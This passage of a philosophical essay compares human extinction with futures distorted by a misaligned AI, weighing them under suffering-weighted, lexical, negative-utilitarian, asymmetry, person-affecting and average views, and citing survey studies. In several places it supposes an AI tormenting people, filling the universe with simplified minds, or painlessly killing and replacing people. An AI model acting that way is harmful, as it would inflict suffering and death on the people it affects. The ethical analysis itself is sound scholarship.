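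Suppose the better-off people in the uneven variant each have 80 units of happiness and 30 of suffering, and the worse-off each have 30 and 80. The average is then 60 units of happiness and 50 of suffering, as in the even version. A weight on units of suffering therefore affects both versions equally, and both turn negative when it exceeds 1.2. Doubling the weight of negative lives changes only the uneven version, because nobody in the even version has a negative life. The even version's average stays at +10, while the uneven version's becomes 0.6 × 50 − 0.4 × 2 × 50 = −10, and its total falls from +100 billion to −100 billion. The uneven version's total reaches zero when the weight on negative lives is 1.5.

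Prioritarians have a principled reason for weighting lives this way, since they favour benefits to the worse off. They usually express this as

value = Σ f(uᵢ)

where f rises ever more slowly as a person's lifetime welfare, uᵢ, increases. Doubling negative welfare is a crude version, with a single kink at zero. A smooth version is f(u) = 100(1 − e^(−u/100)), which turns +50 into about +39 and −50 into about −65. The average for the uneven variant is then about −2, so this version also ranks it just below extinction.

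This f gives a life at zero welfare a value of zero. When the same people exist in every outcome, prioritarians can add any constant to f without changing the ranking. But in a comparison with extinction, subtracting a constant from the value of every life acts as a critical level. As long as f(0) = 0, prioritarians will never rank a future below extinction if everyone in it has a life worth living, however much extra weight they give the worst off. Someone who thinks impaired lives are still bad in the even version needs a different premise.

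### The rates that people give

In *Population ethical intuitions*, Caviola, Althaus and colleagues (2022) asked members of the public how much happiness it takes to outweigh suffering. They ran nine online experiments with participants in the United States. The abstract gives a total of 5,776 participants, but the recruitment figures for the nine studies add up to 4,776, of whom 4,191 remained after exclusions.

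In Study 1a, 474 participants imagined a world of 1,000 people. Some were extremely happy all the time, as if falling in love, and the rest felt as if they were being tortured. Participants stated what percentage of people would have to be happy for it to be better that this world existed than not. Another group imagined a world where each person alternated between the two states, and stated what percentage of the time everyone would have to be happy.

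Study 1b, with 356 participants, varied the intensity. It used a scale from −100, the worst suffering imaginable, to +100, the best bliss imaginable, with −1 and +1 as very mild states. Study 1c, with 278 participants, went furthest towards separating weight from intensity. Participants had to accept that the happiness and suffering were mild and exactly equal, so that the people concerned would regard an hour of each as neutral overall. The average answers, with the ratios they imply, were:

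| Study | What participants weighed | Happy share required | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | Extreme states, across people | 75.6% | 3.1 to 1 |
| 1a | Extreme states, within each life | 75.0% | 3.0 to 1 |
| 1b | Extreme happiness, extreme suffering | 72.0% | 2.6 to 1 |
| 1b | Mild happiness, extreme suffering | 82.0% | 4.5 to 1 |
| 1b | Extreme happiness, mild suffering | 61.9% | 1.6 to 1 |
| 1b | Mild happiness, mild suffering | 64.6% | 1.8 to 1 |
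| 1c | Equal mild states, across people | 61.8% | 1.6 to 1 |
| 1c | Equal mild states, within each life | 60.4% | 1.5 to 1 |

The drop from about 3 to about 1.5 suggests that much of the apparent extra weight on suffering in Study 1a came from people thinking that torture is more intense than falling in love. The extra weight that remains in Study 1c seems to be moral. But the most common answer in that study was 51%, and 37% of participants answered either 50% or 51%, which fits classical utilitarianism with at most a tiebreak. The average of 1.5 therefore combines a large group who weigh happiness and suffering about equally with others who require considerably more happiness.

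In the even version of impaired lives, 60 of every 110 units are happiness, or about 55%. That is below the average within-life requirement of 60.4% in Study 1c, but it meets the most common answer. In the uneven version, 60% of people are happy, slightly below the average requirement of 61.8%. Contented dependence, at 90% happiness, exceeds every average in the table.

I would be wary of using these ratios as values of w, because the participants in Study 1b were clearly not multiplying the number of people by the intensity of their feelings. If mild happiness is +1 and extreme suffering is −100, it takes 100 happy people to balance each unhappy one even at equal weight, so 99% would have to be happy, but participants asked for 82%. When the happiness was extreme and the suffering mild, about 1% would have been enough, but they asked for 62%. They seem to have started from the idea that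 a comfortable majority should be happy and then adjusted a little for intensity.

People's answers also depend on whether they are asked to judge a world or to create one. Caviola and colleagues mention preliminary studies in which participants demanded higher ratios of happy to unhappy people before they would push a button to create a population. The Center for Reducing Suffering, in *Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes*, puts the average in those studies at roughly 100 happy people for each unhappy one. A suffering weight of 100 would make even contented dependence strongly negative, at −455 per life. But the ratio could reflect participants' unwillingness to be responsible for someone's misery rather than their view of which world is better.

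In Studies 2a and 2b, participants rated adding one happy person (+100) or one unhappy person (−100) to a world, on a scale from 1 (much worse) to 7 (much better), where 4 meant equally good. In Study 2a, the world had one million people with neutral lives, and the 157 participants gave an average of 5.06 for adding the happy person and 3.08 for adding the unhappy one. In Study 2b, 369 participants considered either an empty world or one with 10 billion neutral people. The averages were 5.64 and 2.38 for the empty world and 4.74 and 3.14 for the full one. In both studies the two effects were about equally strong, so the extra weight on suffering disappeared. The results also mean that these participants did not hold the procreation asymmetry.

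Participants again gave suffering extra weight in Study 3a, in which 789 people chose between civilizations that differed tenfold in size. They preferred the smaller unhappy civilization more strongly than they preferred the larger happy one. As the numbers rose, the first preference grew, while the second weakened and then reversed, so that participants preferred one billion happy people to ten billion. Some participants worried about overcrowding, even though the instructions ruled it out.

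The remaining studies tested whether people care about average or total welfare. In Study 3b, 825 participants compared populations with equal totals, such as 4,000 people at +60 and 6,000 at +40, and strongly preferred the higher average. Only 47% recognized that the totals were the same. The 461 participants in Study 3c on average favoured 1,000 people at +100 over 100,000 at +50, and even over a billion at +50. When the larger population was at +90, they on average favoured it. Participants told to reflect shifted somewhat towards favouring the higher total.

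Study 3d had 482 participants. Those in its unhappy condition compared a civilization of 1,000 people at −100 with one that contained the same 1,000 and another 1,000 at −10, −50 or −90. On average, they favoured the larger civilization in every case, even when the extra people were at −90, close to the worst suffering imaginable. The preference was weaker at −90 than at −10, and it persisted among those told to reflect. Yet when asked in the abstract, participants said it is bad to add unhappy people even if they are less unhappy than average. About 35% gave answers that conflicted in this way.

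Taken at face value, the concrete answers imply that an AI tormenting a population could make things better by adding ten billion people at −90. Few people would accept that on reflection, and the participants rejected the principle behind it. Caviola and colleagues suggest that people judged each civilization as a whole, perhaps as if it were one person's life. That seems right to me, but it also gives us less reason to rely on the exchange rates, because participants in Study 1a gave almost identical answers for populations and for single lives.

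David Reinstein of The Unjournal, which commissioned two expert evaluations of the paper, called it a strong start that needs follow-up before anyone can be reasonably confident about general intuitions. The studies provide decent evidence that many people give some extra weight to suffering, but rather poor evidence of how much.

### Suffering risks

Even counting suffering 100 times as heavily as happiness makes little difference when happy lives vastly outnumber miserable ones. Sotala and Gloor define a suffering risk as a risk of severe suffering on an astronomical scale, far exceeding all the suffering that has existed on Earth so far. Their definition sets a minimum amount of suffering but doesn't specify how much happiness exists alongside it.

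David Althaus and Lukas Gloor describe a future with 10^35 happy beings and 10^25 unhappy ones. The unhappy beings outnumber all the humans who have ever lived by about a hundred trillion to one, but they make up only one in ten billion of the population, the same proportion as a single person in one of the three futures. If each happy being is at +50 and each unhappy one at −100, the suffering cancels one five-billionth of the happiness. A finite weight on negative lives would have to exceed five billion to make this future worse than extinction.

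Conversely, an outcome can be worse than extinction without containing astronomical suffering. Torment ranks below extinction, but its ten billion terrible lives may well contain too little suffering to count as astronomical, given that roughly a hundred billion humans and an enormous number of animals have already lived.

Sotala and Gloor therefore distinguish an astronomical suffering outcome from a *net suffering outcome*, in which unhappy lives outnumber happy ones at some time. They call a net suffering outcome *pan-generational* if unhappy lives outnumber happy ones among everyone who will ever live. They suggest that classical utilitarians might accept astronomical suffering, or a period of net suffering, if it led to a much larger number of happy lives later, but would always want to avoid a pan-generational net suffering outcome.

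A "suffering risk" is not necessarily a risk of something worse than extinction. Someone who thinks the future Althaus and Gloor describe is worse than extinction almost certainly believes that some suffering cannot be outweighed by any amount of happiness.

### Suffering that no happiness can outweigh

In *The weight of suffering*, Mogensen (2022) uses the term *lexical threshold negative utilitarianism* for the view that some suffering cannot be outweighed by any amount of happiness. "Lexical" means that one consideration takes complete priority over another, as the first letter of a word takes priority over the second in dictionary order. On this view, some lives are so bad overall that adding even one makes the world worse, no matter how many good lives are added with it or how good they are.

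Enough happiness can outweigh suffering at welfare levels above the threshold, but no amount can outweigh suffering below it. If the threshold lies between −50 and −100, the view alone doesn't settle whether impaired lives or contented dependence are worse than extinction, and someone who holds it could still use w = 1 for both. But contented dependence with one additional person in torment would rank below extinction, as would Althaus and Gloor's future.

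Many people find a threshold plausible when they think about Ursula Le Guin's story "The Ones Who Walk Away from Omelas", in which the happiness of a whole city depends on the misery of one child locked in a cellar. Some citizens leave when they find out, and readers tend to sympathize with them. Mogensen thinks readers sympathize because they judge that the city is wronging the child. Walking away doesn't help the child, so it makes more sense as a refusal to be complicit than as an attempt to improve the world.

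He tests this by imagining that the child lives in a far-off country and that the city's happiness doesn't depend on her suffering, though rescuing her would destroy that happiness. In this version, he no longer feels that the happiness is too little to justify letting her suffering continue. Mayerfeld reports that his own intuition about a similar case from William James stays the same even when nobody uses the sufferer as a means. At that point their intuitions differ, and neither has much further argument to offer the other.

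### A sequence of small steps

The main difficulty for thresholds is that suffering seems to vary by degrees. Ten trillion lives at −99 look clearly worse than ten billion at −100, because there are a thousand times more people and each is only slightly better off. The same goes for a thousand times as many again at −98. After 99 steps, there are 10^307 lives at −1. If each population is worse than the one before, and "worse than" is transitive, this last population of people with barely negative lives is worse than ten billion people in torment.

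Philosophers call that result the *reverse repugnant conclusion*. Anyone who rejects it has to reject one of the steps or give up transitivity. Rejecting a step means holding that, somewhere on the scale, ten billion lives are worse than any number of lives that are one point better. The one-point gap is arbitrary, since we could make the steps as small as we like.

A defender might put the threshold at the point where someone would do anything to make the suffering stop. That would at least be a change in kind, but people just on either side of it would still have almost the same lives. Another reply is that neither population is worse near the threshold, so the boundary is blurred instead of sharp. This makes the view less arbitrary, but adding ever more people still eventually stops making any difference to the comparison. I think the argument shows that a threshold is hard to accept.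 It doesn't show that the reverse repugnant conclusion is easier to accept, and many people find that conclusion very hard to believe.

If torment takes complete priority over happiness, even a one-in-a-trillion chance of a single life in torment seems to outweigh everything else. But if we ignore chances that small, we may ignore each of a trillion such risks even though one of them will probably come true. Mogensen cites Michael Huemer's objection that lexical theories become absurd under risk, and notes that several philosophers have tried to answer it.

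### How one tortured life comes to outweigh any number of good ones

Someone can reject thresholds between happiness and suffering while holding other beliefs that together imply them. Mogensen's argument for this starts from two substantive premises. The first denies the reverse repugnant conclusion by holding that some number of tortured lives, say ten billion, is worse than any number of lives that are only just not worth living. The second is that any number of good lives, however wonderful, can be outweighed by enough barely negative lives, making the combination worse than adding nobody.

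He also assumes that we can always rank two populations, that the ranking is transitive, and that it doesn't depend on unaffected people.

1. Suppose that one tortured life were no worse than some number of barely negative lives, say a million.
2. Replace ten billion tortured lives one at a time, each with a million barely negative ones. No replacement makes things better.
3. Ten billion tortured lives would then be no worse than 10^16 barely negative ones, which contradicts the denial of the reverse repugnant conclusion. So a single tortured life must be worse than any number of barely negative lives.
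4. Now take any population of good lives. Some number of barely negative lives would outweigh them.
5. One tortured life is worse than all of those barely negative lives, so it outweighs the good lives too.

The conclusion is striking because neither premise compares torture with happiness. Mogensen doesn't endorse it, and thinks its worst implication is that extinction appears desirable, since someone in the future will almost certainly have a life below the threshold. A defender could set the threshold so low that perhaps nobody will ever fall below it, or reply that judging one outcome better than another doesn't commit us to bringing it about. The first reply might be harder to rely on if an AI got human values slightly wrong.

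Giving up the assumption that we can always rank populations helps little. It still leaves the weaker conclusion that some fixed number of tortured lives outweighs any number of good ones. If that number is ten billion, we should expect tortured lives alone to reach it. Mogensen cites an estimate of 10^28 future people, so the expected number of tortured lives would stay under ten billion only if each person's chance of such a life were below one in a billion billion.

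We could instead accept the reverse repugnant conclusion, as classical utilitarians do. Blackorby and colleagues say they don't see what is repugnant about it. Mogensen also considers the view that the tortured population is neither worse nor better than a sufficiently large population of barely negative lives. But that view still implies that extinction would not be worse than a future with enough tortured lives, however good the rest of that future was.

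### Goods that outweigh any number of slightly bad lives

The remaining option is to deny that good lives can always be outweighed. Lexical total utilitarianism, a version of the total view, does this by giving each life two numbers, (a, b), where a measures deep goods and bads such as meaning or autonomy and b measures trivial ones. We add up each number across the population and compare populations by their total a, using total b only to break ties. A life barely worth living has a = 0 and a small positive b, while a life barely not worth living has a = 0 and a small negative b.

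Suppose a future contains ten billion people at (1, 0) and 10^40 simple minds at (0, −1). The total is (10^10, −10^40), which ranks above extinction at (0, 0) because the first number takes priority. Adding more slightly unhappy minds could not change that. Torment involves deep bads, so it lowers the first number. If a tormented life is at (−10, 0), it cancels out ten people at (1, 0), but eleven would outweigh it. The view therefore avoids both the reverse repugnant conclusion and the conclusion that one tortured life outweighs everything.

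Jacob Nebel has proposed a more complicated ordering. Under it, a population with a large enough advantage in deep goods always ranks higher, while one with a smaller advantage can rank higher only if its deficit in trivial goods isn't too large in proportion. This prevents a tiny advantage in meaning from outweighing any amount of discomfort, but it leaves some populations unranked.

On the lexical view, what the bad lives lack matters when judging near misses. An AI that filled the universe with simplified minds might produce an enormous number of lives only slightly below neutral, and on this view a modest number of people with meaningful lives would justify them all. This is hard to accept, and Mogensen agrees that it may count against the view, but argues that the alternatives are bad enough to make the view more attractive.

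The premise that good lives can always be outweighed also affects how we judge the world as it is. There are around 10,000 trillion ants, and a cod can lay a million eggs, of which almost none become adults. If these short lives are even slightly worse than no life at all, the premise implies that together they could easily outweigh everything good in human life. An optimist who rejects the premise can more easily deny this.

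### Giving happiness no weight

The name "negative utilitarianism" goes back to readings of Karl Popper, who wrote that "pain cannot be outweighed by pleasure" and proposed aiming for the least avoidable suffering for all. If only suffering counts, torment (1,000 billion units of suffering), impaired lives (500 billion) and contented dependence (50 billion) all rank below a painless extinction, provided that the extinction doesn't increase suffering elsewhere. Raising the happiness in contented dependence from 45 to a million would not change this.

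One argument for such a view is that happiness is just the absence of suffering. Sotala and Gloor describe a tradition that holds this, with roots in Epicureanism and Buddhism. In this tradition, pleasure matters because it takes our attention off cravings, worries and discomforts, and a tranquil mind that lacks nothing is already in a perfect state. If that is right, nothing positive can offset suffering, and even the best possible life is only as good as no life. But someone who wasn't suffering seems to gain something when she enjoys music, and defenders of the tradition have to explain that gain as relief from a craving she hadn't noticed.

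The standard objection to negative utilitarianism comes from R. N. Smart's *Negative Utilitarianism* (1958). He imagines a ruler with a weapon that can instantly and painlessly destroy the human race. Everyone alive would suffer at least a little if they went on living, so a negative utilitarian ruler ought to use the weapon. His brother, J. J. C. Smart, thought in a later article of the same title that charity should keep us from attributing this view to Popper, and Mogensen notes that Popper himself disowned the interpretation.

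Mogensen credits Simon Knutsson with pointing out a gap in the objection as stated. Killing every human would end human suffering, but animals would go on suffering, and humans might have reduced that suffering had they survived. The conclusion would follow directly only if the weapon destroyed all sentient life.

*The world destruction argument* (Knutsson, 2019) also gives a more general reply. Suppose that someone could kill everyone and replace them with beings whose lives contained more happiness. Traditional utilitarianism would require this, just as negative utilitarianism would require using Smart's weapon. People who reject negative utilitarianism because of the weapon and then adopt traditional utilitarianism need to explain why mass replacement is so much less troubling. The reply also applies directly to AI. On the total view, if an AI painlessly killed ten billion people whose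 lives were at +10 and replaced them with ten billion others at +20, the outcome could be better than if it had left the first group alone.

This is a good reply to the charge that only negative utilitarianism can justify murder. According to the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to Gustafsson’s “Against Negative Utilitarianism”*, Johan Gustafsson, a critic of the view, concedes that many common objections to it have counterparts for classical utilitarianism, so he looks for new objections that don't.

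Writers disagree about how much support the view has. Mogensen writes that few contemporary philosophers take it seriously. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Point-by-point critique of “Why I’m Not a Negative Utilitarian”* cites Knutsson's list of academics who have endorsed it or something close to it, including J. W. N. Watkins, who called himself "sort of negative utilitarian". Fricke (2002), in *Verschiedene Versionen des negativen Utilitarismus* (Various Versions of Negative Utilitarianism), examined several ways of giving pain priority over pleasure and found none satisfactory as a basis for benevolence. He thought two preference-based versions deserved more study.

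We can also remove the killing from Smart's example. Suppose that nobody chooses between an empty future and one where ten billion people each have 1,000 units of happiness and one unit of suffering. Negative utilitarianism still ranks the empty future higher. Knutsson's replacement case doesn't answer this, because here nobody kills anyone. The total view has its own hard comparison of outcomes, the repugnant conclusion, so a negative utilitarian can again say that both views have implications that are hard to accept. But anyone who would rank contented dependence below extinction purely because of its 5 units of suffering per life should expect to say the same about this much happier future.

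## Do additional good lives count in favour of survival?

Someone can give full weight to happiness within a life and still deny that adding another happy person makes the world better. Jan Narveson said that we are "in favour of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people". Broome (2005), in *Should We Value Population?*, thinks most people share this intuition and uses road safety to show how much it matters. Safer roads save people who go on to have children, and the total welfare of their descendants will usually far exceed their own. But economists leave those descendants out when they value road safety. Scarce resources can't explain this, because existing people use resources too, and nobody thinks that is a reason to let them die.

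Few people are neutral about creating miserable lives. The *procreation asymmetry* is the view that adding a bad life makes the world worse, while adding a good life makes it neither better nor worse. Mogensen (2021), in *Do not go gentle*, notes that other versions concern moral reasons or obligations instead of value. A couple might have no duty to have a child even if the world would be better with the child in it, and Broome suspects that part of the intuition survives as a claim about duty. Only the version about value helps to rank distorted survival against extinction.

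A thought experiment from the Center for Reducing Suffering tries to separate extinction from the violence, frustrated plans and violated consent that people usually associate with it. It imagines a world whose inhabitants all strongly prefer not to have children and are no worse off for having none. If nothing seems to have gone wrong when the last of them dies, new happy lives may not matter for their own sake. But a reader might approve only because these people are entitled to decide for themselves, and still think the outcome worse than one with happy descendants.

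### The miserable few

Nils Holtug argues that the asymmetry favours extinction. He imagines the last few people on Earth deciding whether to have children, and Mogensen simplifies the case by supposing the choice would not affect their own happiness. Some of the billions who might descend from them would surely be miserable. On the asymmetry, that misery counts against creating them and the happiness of the others counts for nothing, so it seems better to let humanity end.

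In the uneven variant of impaired lives, 60% of people are at +50 and 40% are at −50. On the total view, the good lives add 300 billion and the bad lives subtract 200 billion. On Holtug's reasoning, only the bad lives count, so the future is worth −200 billion and ranks below extinction. The even version, with everyone at +10, is worth zero on the same reasoning because nobody has a bad life.

This reasoning applies to far more than near misses. Contented dependence also has a total value of zero, and a single miserable person would make it worse than extinction. The same is true of any future that humans could realistically hope for, including one in which alignment succeeds completely. Someone who ranks distorted survival below extinction on these grounds should rank nearly every kind of survival below it too.

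### How a neutral addition can cancel a loss

Holtug's inference depends on what "neither better nor worse" means. As with critical ranges, it can't mean "equally good", because then it wouldn't matter whether an added person had a welfare level of 5 or 6.

This kind of neutrality has a surprising consequence, which Mogensen illustrates with two people, Afryea and Beom-seok:

| Outcome | Afryea | Beom-seok |
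|---|---|---|
| Afryea alone | 5 | never exists |
| Unequal pair | 5 | 1 |
| Equal pair | 4 | 4 |

1. The unequal pair is not worse than Afryea alone, because it only adds a life worth living.
2. The equal pair is better than the unequal pair. The same two people exist, they are equally well off, and their total welfare is 8 instead of 6.
3. So the equal pair is not worse than Afryea alone. If it were, the unequal pair, which is worse still, would be too.

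Yet Afryea has less in the equal pair than she has alone. The only other difference is that Beom-seok exists, which was supposed to be neutral but has cancelled her loss. Broome calls this *greedy* neutrality, because it can "swallow up bad things and neutralize them".

Holtug's inference depends on the principle that a bad thing plus a neutral thing is a bad thing, which Johann Frick calls the decomposition principle. Greedy neutrality violates it. Without the principle, Holtug can't conclude that a future is worse than nothing just because some of its lives are bad and the rest are neutral.

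Another of Mogensen's cases includes a life below zero. In the first world, Afryea exists alone at welfare level 5. The second world adds Beom-seok and Csaba, both at 1. By neutrality, the first world is not better than the second. The third world is like the second, except that Beom-seok is at −1 and Csaba is at 5. Since Csaba gains 4 and Beom-seok loses 2, the third world seems better overall than the second. If it is, the first world is not better than the third either, even though the third adds a bad life as well as a good one.

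The same argument is harder to make for the uneven variant. Suppose its ten billion people all had lives at +1. By neutrality, that future would not be worse than extinction. Moving from that future to the uneven variant would mean that six billion people gain 49 each, or 294 billion in total, and four billion lose 51 each, or 204 billion. If that exchange is an improvement, the uneven variant isn't worse than extinction. But it pushes four billion people below zero so that others can flourish, and anyone who gives negative lives double weight will call it a loss. Either way, the asymmetry alone doesn't decide whether the uneven variant is worse than extinction.

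Torment is simpler because it contains no good lives to offset the bad ones. Under the asymmetry, it is worse than extinction with or without the decomposition principle.

Frick has since proposed keeping the loss from disappearing by letting the ranking depend on which outcomes are available. If the only options are Afryea alone and the equal pair, he ranks Afryea alone higher. If all three outcomes are available, he ranks the unequal pair below Afryea alone, because choosing it would be unjust to Beom-seok when the equal pair was possible. Mogensen objects that outcomes can come about without anyone choosing them, and it is hard to see why the equal pair should be worse than Afryea alone only when someone is choosing. The objection matters for near misses because the future that results may be one that nobody chose.

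### The same greed cancels goods

Anyone who hopes to use greedy neutrality to defend survival faces the reverse problem, because neutrality can prevent an apparent improvement from counting as one. Suppose Afryea would have a wellbeing of 5 if she existed alone, but 6 if Beom-seok also existed at 1. Adding him seems to make things better, since she gains and his life is worth living. But a world with both of them at 5 would be better still, because it is equal and has a total of 10 instead of 7. By neutrality, that world is not better than Afryea alone at 5, so the world in which she gains isn't either.

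The result extends to contented dependence. Suppose the eight billion people now alive would each gain 10 if they survived under the AI's care, and that ten billion new people would then live at +40. Relative to extinction, the total is 480 billion. In a second future, the existing people gain nothing and the same new people live at +50, for a total of 500 billion. If a larger total is better when the same people exist, the second future is better than the first. But the second future only adds good lives, so by neutrality it isn't better than extinction. Contented dependence therefore isn't better than extinction either, even though everyone now alive would gain from it and all the new lives would be good.

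One reply to the argument is to put an upper limit on neutrality, as a critical range does. If the limit were +45, adding people at +50 would be an improvement, so the argument would fail. But sufficiently good lives would then count in favour of survival, which contradicts the asymmetry.

Broome thinks greediness makes the intuition useless as a guide to value. He expects climate change to kill tens of millions of people over the centuries and to alter how many people are ever born. If changes in population are neutral in the greedy way, they will probably cancel out the badness of the deaths, and climate change will be neither good nor bad. He finds this absurd and concludes that there is at most one neutral level of welfare, so almost every extra life makes the world either better or worse. Others, including Frick, Wlodek Rabinowicz and Jacob Nebel, think it more reasonable to give up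 the decomposition principle.

Broome's point has particular force here because the more two populations differ, the more room there is for swallowing, and few differ as much as those that result from extinction and from a long future. Defenders of the asymmetry can still say that torment is worse than extinction, but they will often have to say that neither extinction nor a future with many good lives is better than the other.

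### Is it always a harm to be born?

David Benatar applies a similar asymmetry within a single life. He holds that avoiding pain is good even if the person who would have felt it never exists, while missing pleasure is bad only if there is someone to miss it. On this view, life has disadvantages but no advantages compared with never existing. He concludes that coming into existence harms everyone who will suffer at all, and that it would be better if there were no more people or other conscious beings.

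Benatar's conclusion would rank all three futures below extinction, because every life in them contains some suffering.

The step from "disadvantages and no advantages" to "worse overall" again assumes that a bad thing plus a neutral thing is bad. Mogensen argues that Benatar has his own reasons to reject this assumption. Consider Csaba's welfare in two periods of his life:

| Possible life | First period | Second period |
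|---|---|---|
| Never exists | none | none |
| Mild pleasure | 1 | 1 |
| Bliss, then mild suffering | 5 | −1 |

Benatar accepts that a life of mild pleasure without any suffering is no worse for Csaba than never existing. A life of bliss followed by mild suffering seems better for him than that life. If so, the life of bliss can't be worse for him than never existing either, even though it includes suffering. To avoid this conclusion, Benatar would apparently have to deny that enduring some pain for the sake of greater happiness can ever make a life better.

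This reply is strong for contented dependence, since most people would choose a life with 45 units of happiness and 5 of suffering over a nearly blank life with one unit of happiness and nothing else. It is less clearly strong for impaired lives. The total view prefers 60 units of happiness with 50 of suffering to the nearly blank life, but a cautious person might not. If the nearly blank life is better for her, Mogensen's argument doesn't show that an impaired life is at least as good for her as never existing. A life of torment has no happiness to offset its suffering, so rejecting Benatar's argument doesn't change the verdict on torment.

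### Only the people alive now

On the narrowest *person-affecting* view, only effects on people who already exist make an outcome better or worse, so possible future people count neither for nor against it. The values of survival and extinction then differ only because of what happens to the present generation. Broome measures both the benefit of continuing to live and the harm of death as the overall goodness of someone's life if she goes on living, minus its overall goodness if she dies now.

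Suppose a typical person is halfway through her life, with a welfare of +30 so far, and each future gives her half the lifetime welfare used for it above:

| Future | Rest of her life | Lifetime if she survives | Lifetime if she dies now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Torment | −50 | −20 | +30 |
| Impaired lives | +5 | +35 | +30 |
| Contented dependence | +20 | +50 | +30 |

For eight billion such people, torment is worse than extinction by 400 billion units of welfare, while impaired lives are better than extinction by 40 billion and contented dependence by 160 billion. Each person's welfare so far is the same in every outcome, so only the rest of her life affects the ranking.

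How much harm a death does depends on what it is compared with. Mogensen discusses Jeff McMahan's example of a young woman killed by a bus. If we compared her death with a case in which the bus injured her so badly that she died a few weeks later, it would hardly seem a loss. McMahan therefore compares it with a life in which the accident never happened. Mogensen suggests treating extinction the same way, by comparing it with a future in which its cause is removed as completely as possible.

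That is sensible when asking how bad an AI catastrophe would be, but it leaves distorted survival out of the comparison. If the rest of a person's life would have been worth +45 without the misaligned AI, death is 45 worse for her than that life. But it is only 5 worse than an impaired life, and 50 better than a life of torment. One can consistently call extinction a disaster for everyone alive and rank a particular kind of survival below it.

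The narrow view gives sensible answers as long as the AI treats every generation alike. But if the AI kept everyone now alive comfortable and then tormented their descendants for a million years, the view would rank that future above extinction, however many descendants there were, and hardly anyone would accept that. The obvious fix is to count future lives when they are bad, but this brings back the procreation asymmetry and the problem of how bad lives combine with neutral ones.

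The verdict would also change over time. Once the tormented descendants were alive, they would be the people who count, and on the same view, a painless end would be better than carrying on. Broome objects to this kind of relativity when he discusses giving less weight to future welfare. Someone could do what the theory requires, knowing that it would later require her to undo it.

### Better than the average

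*Average utilitarianism* gives extra lives a different role. It ranks outcomes by total welfare divided by the number of people, so an extra life improves the world if it is above the average and makes it worse if it is below. *Variable-value views* lie between the average view and the total view. In their simplest form,

value = average welfare × g(N)

where N is the number of people and g rises towards a ceiling. In a small population, an extra person can count for nearly as much as on the total view. In a very large one, g hardly rises any further, and what matters is almost entirely the average.

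Parfit's *Hell Three* illustrates a problem with the average view. Most people in it have lives much worse than nothing, because sadistic tyrants make them suffer. If these people have children, the tyrants will make the children suffer slightly less than their parents. The average view implies that it would be better to have the children. Most population ethicists find this extremely implausible, although many participants surveyed by Caviola and colleagues judged concrete cases much as the average view does.

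An average has to include everyone who ever lives, so extinction does not leave an empty world to compare with survival. It leaves the *background population*, which consists of those who exist whichever outcome occurs, such as past humans and animals and any aliens elsewhere. If B individuals with an average welfare of b exist in the background, adding N people with an average of u changes the overall average by

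N × (u − b) / (B + N)

The result is positive exactly when u is above b. When B is much larger than N, the denominator is nearly constant, so the change is almost proportional to N × (u − b). Critical-level utilitarianism would use this same sum, N × (u − b), if its critical level were b.

*Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (Tarsney and Thomas 2020) proves a general version of this result. If critical-level utilitarianism with critical level b ranks one population above another, the average view ranks them in the same order when the background population is large enough and its average welfare is b. The same holds for variable-value views, although they have no general formula for how large the background must be.

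The background population on Earth is large. Tarsney and Thomas suppose, conservatively, that only mammals count and that 100 billion of them have been alive at any time in the past 66 million years. If a tenth die and are replaced each year, about 6.6 × 10^17 mammals have lived in that period. They then weight each animal by its lifespan and number of cortical neurons relative to a human's, using mice to represent all nonhuman mammals. This reduces the total to about 2.3 × 10^13, which is still over 2,000 times the population of any of the three futures.

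How well these lives went is much harder to know. If short-lived wild animals dominate the background, Tarsney and Thomas expect an average very close to zero and probably slightly negative. If large alien civilizations dominate it, the average could be almost anything. Using the average as a critical level gives the following values, in billions:

| Background average | Torment | Impaired lives | Contented dependence |
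|---|---|---|---|
| −110 | +100 | +1,200 | +1,500 |
| −1 | −990 | +110 | +410 |
| +30 | −1,300 | −200 | +100 |
| +60 | −1,600 | −500 | −200 |

In the first row, adding ten billion people in torment counts as an improvement because everyone else has been even worse off. A background that bad is far-fetched, but a milder one may not be. If past animals average −10, an AI that creates ten billion people at −5 raises the average, so that future ranks above extinction even though nobody in it has a life worth living. In the last row, contented dependence ranks below extinction because aliens we will never meet have better lives.

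Both results seem to count heavily against the average view. A large background population makes the size of our future matter more on this view, so its defenders can't dismiss the rest of the universe as too remote to matter. Tarsney and Thomas compare adding 10^17 future people at a welfare of 2 with raising ten billion existing people from 1 to 1.5. Adding the future people is about twice as valuable without a background population, and about 40 million times as valuable with 10^20 background individuals whose welfare averages zero. They note that much the same reasoning applies in reverse if future people would fall below the background average. A large distorted future could then be an enormous loss, even though critics often describe the average view as insensitive to numbers.

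The average view could instead count only those who live in the part of the future that a choice can affect. Tarsney and Thomas answer with an example in which two people, acting one after the other, both accept this restricted view. The first must create either one person at welfare 0, who will die before the second acts, or one person at −1, who will live later. The second must then create either three people at 5 or one person at 6. If the first creates the person at 0, the second will ignore that life and create one person at 6, for an average of 3 by the first person's count. If the first creates the person at −1, the second will create three people at 5, because a larger group reduces the bad life's effect on the average, which is then 3.5. So the first creates the bad life, although both would have preferred the person at 0 followed by three people at 5.

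The restriction also makes it harder to rank survival against extinction. If only future humans counted, extinction would leave nobody to average over, and the average view assigns no value to an empty population.

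## How bad is extinction compared with a permanently distorted future?

So far X, the badness of extinction in itself, has been zero, which many people would find absurd. But the obvious objection to extinction, that it ends every hope of a good future, also applies to a permanently distorted future. If humanity could have flourished for a million years, it loses those years either way, so the loss can't make one outcome worse than the other.

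Nick Bostrom's definition of an existential risk, which Mogensen quotes, covers both the premature extinction of intelligent life that originated on Earth and the "permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". Grouping these outcomes makes sense for someone deciding what to prevent, since both are terrible compared with success, but it doesn't help anyone choose between them.

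Suppose that without the near miss, ten billion people would have had splendid lives at +100. On the total view, the outcomes then fall short of that future by these amounts, in billions:

| Outcome | Total | Shortfall from the good future |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 0 | 1,000 |
| Torment | −1,000 | 2,000 |
| Impaired lives | +100 | 900 |
| Contented dependence | +400 | 600 |

The order and the gaps are the same as when extinction was the baseline. Entering the lost 1,000 billion as X would be a mistake, because it would count against extinction alone a loss that torment also involves. Torment would then tie with extinction. With a larger good future, this mistake would outweigh everything else in the comparison. Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, cites estimates that the universe could hold at least 10^58 digital people. If someone counted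 even one unit for each of them against extinction alone, no torment of ten billion people could rank below it.

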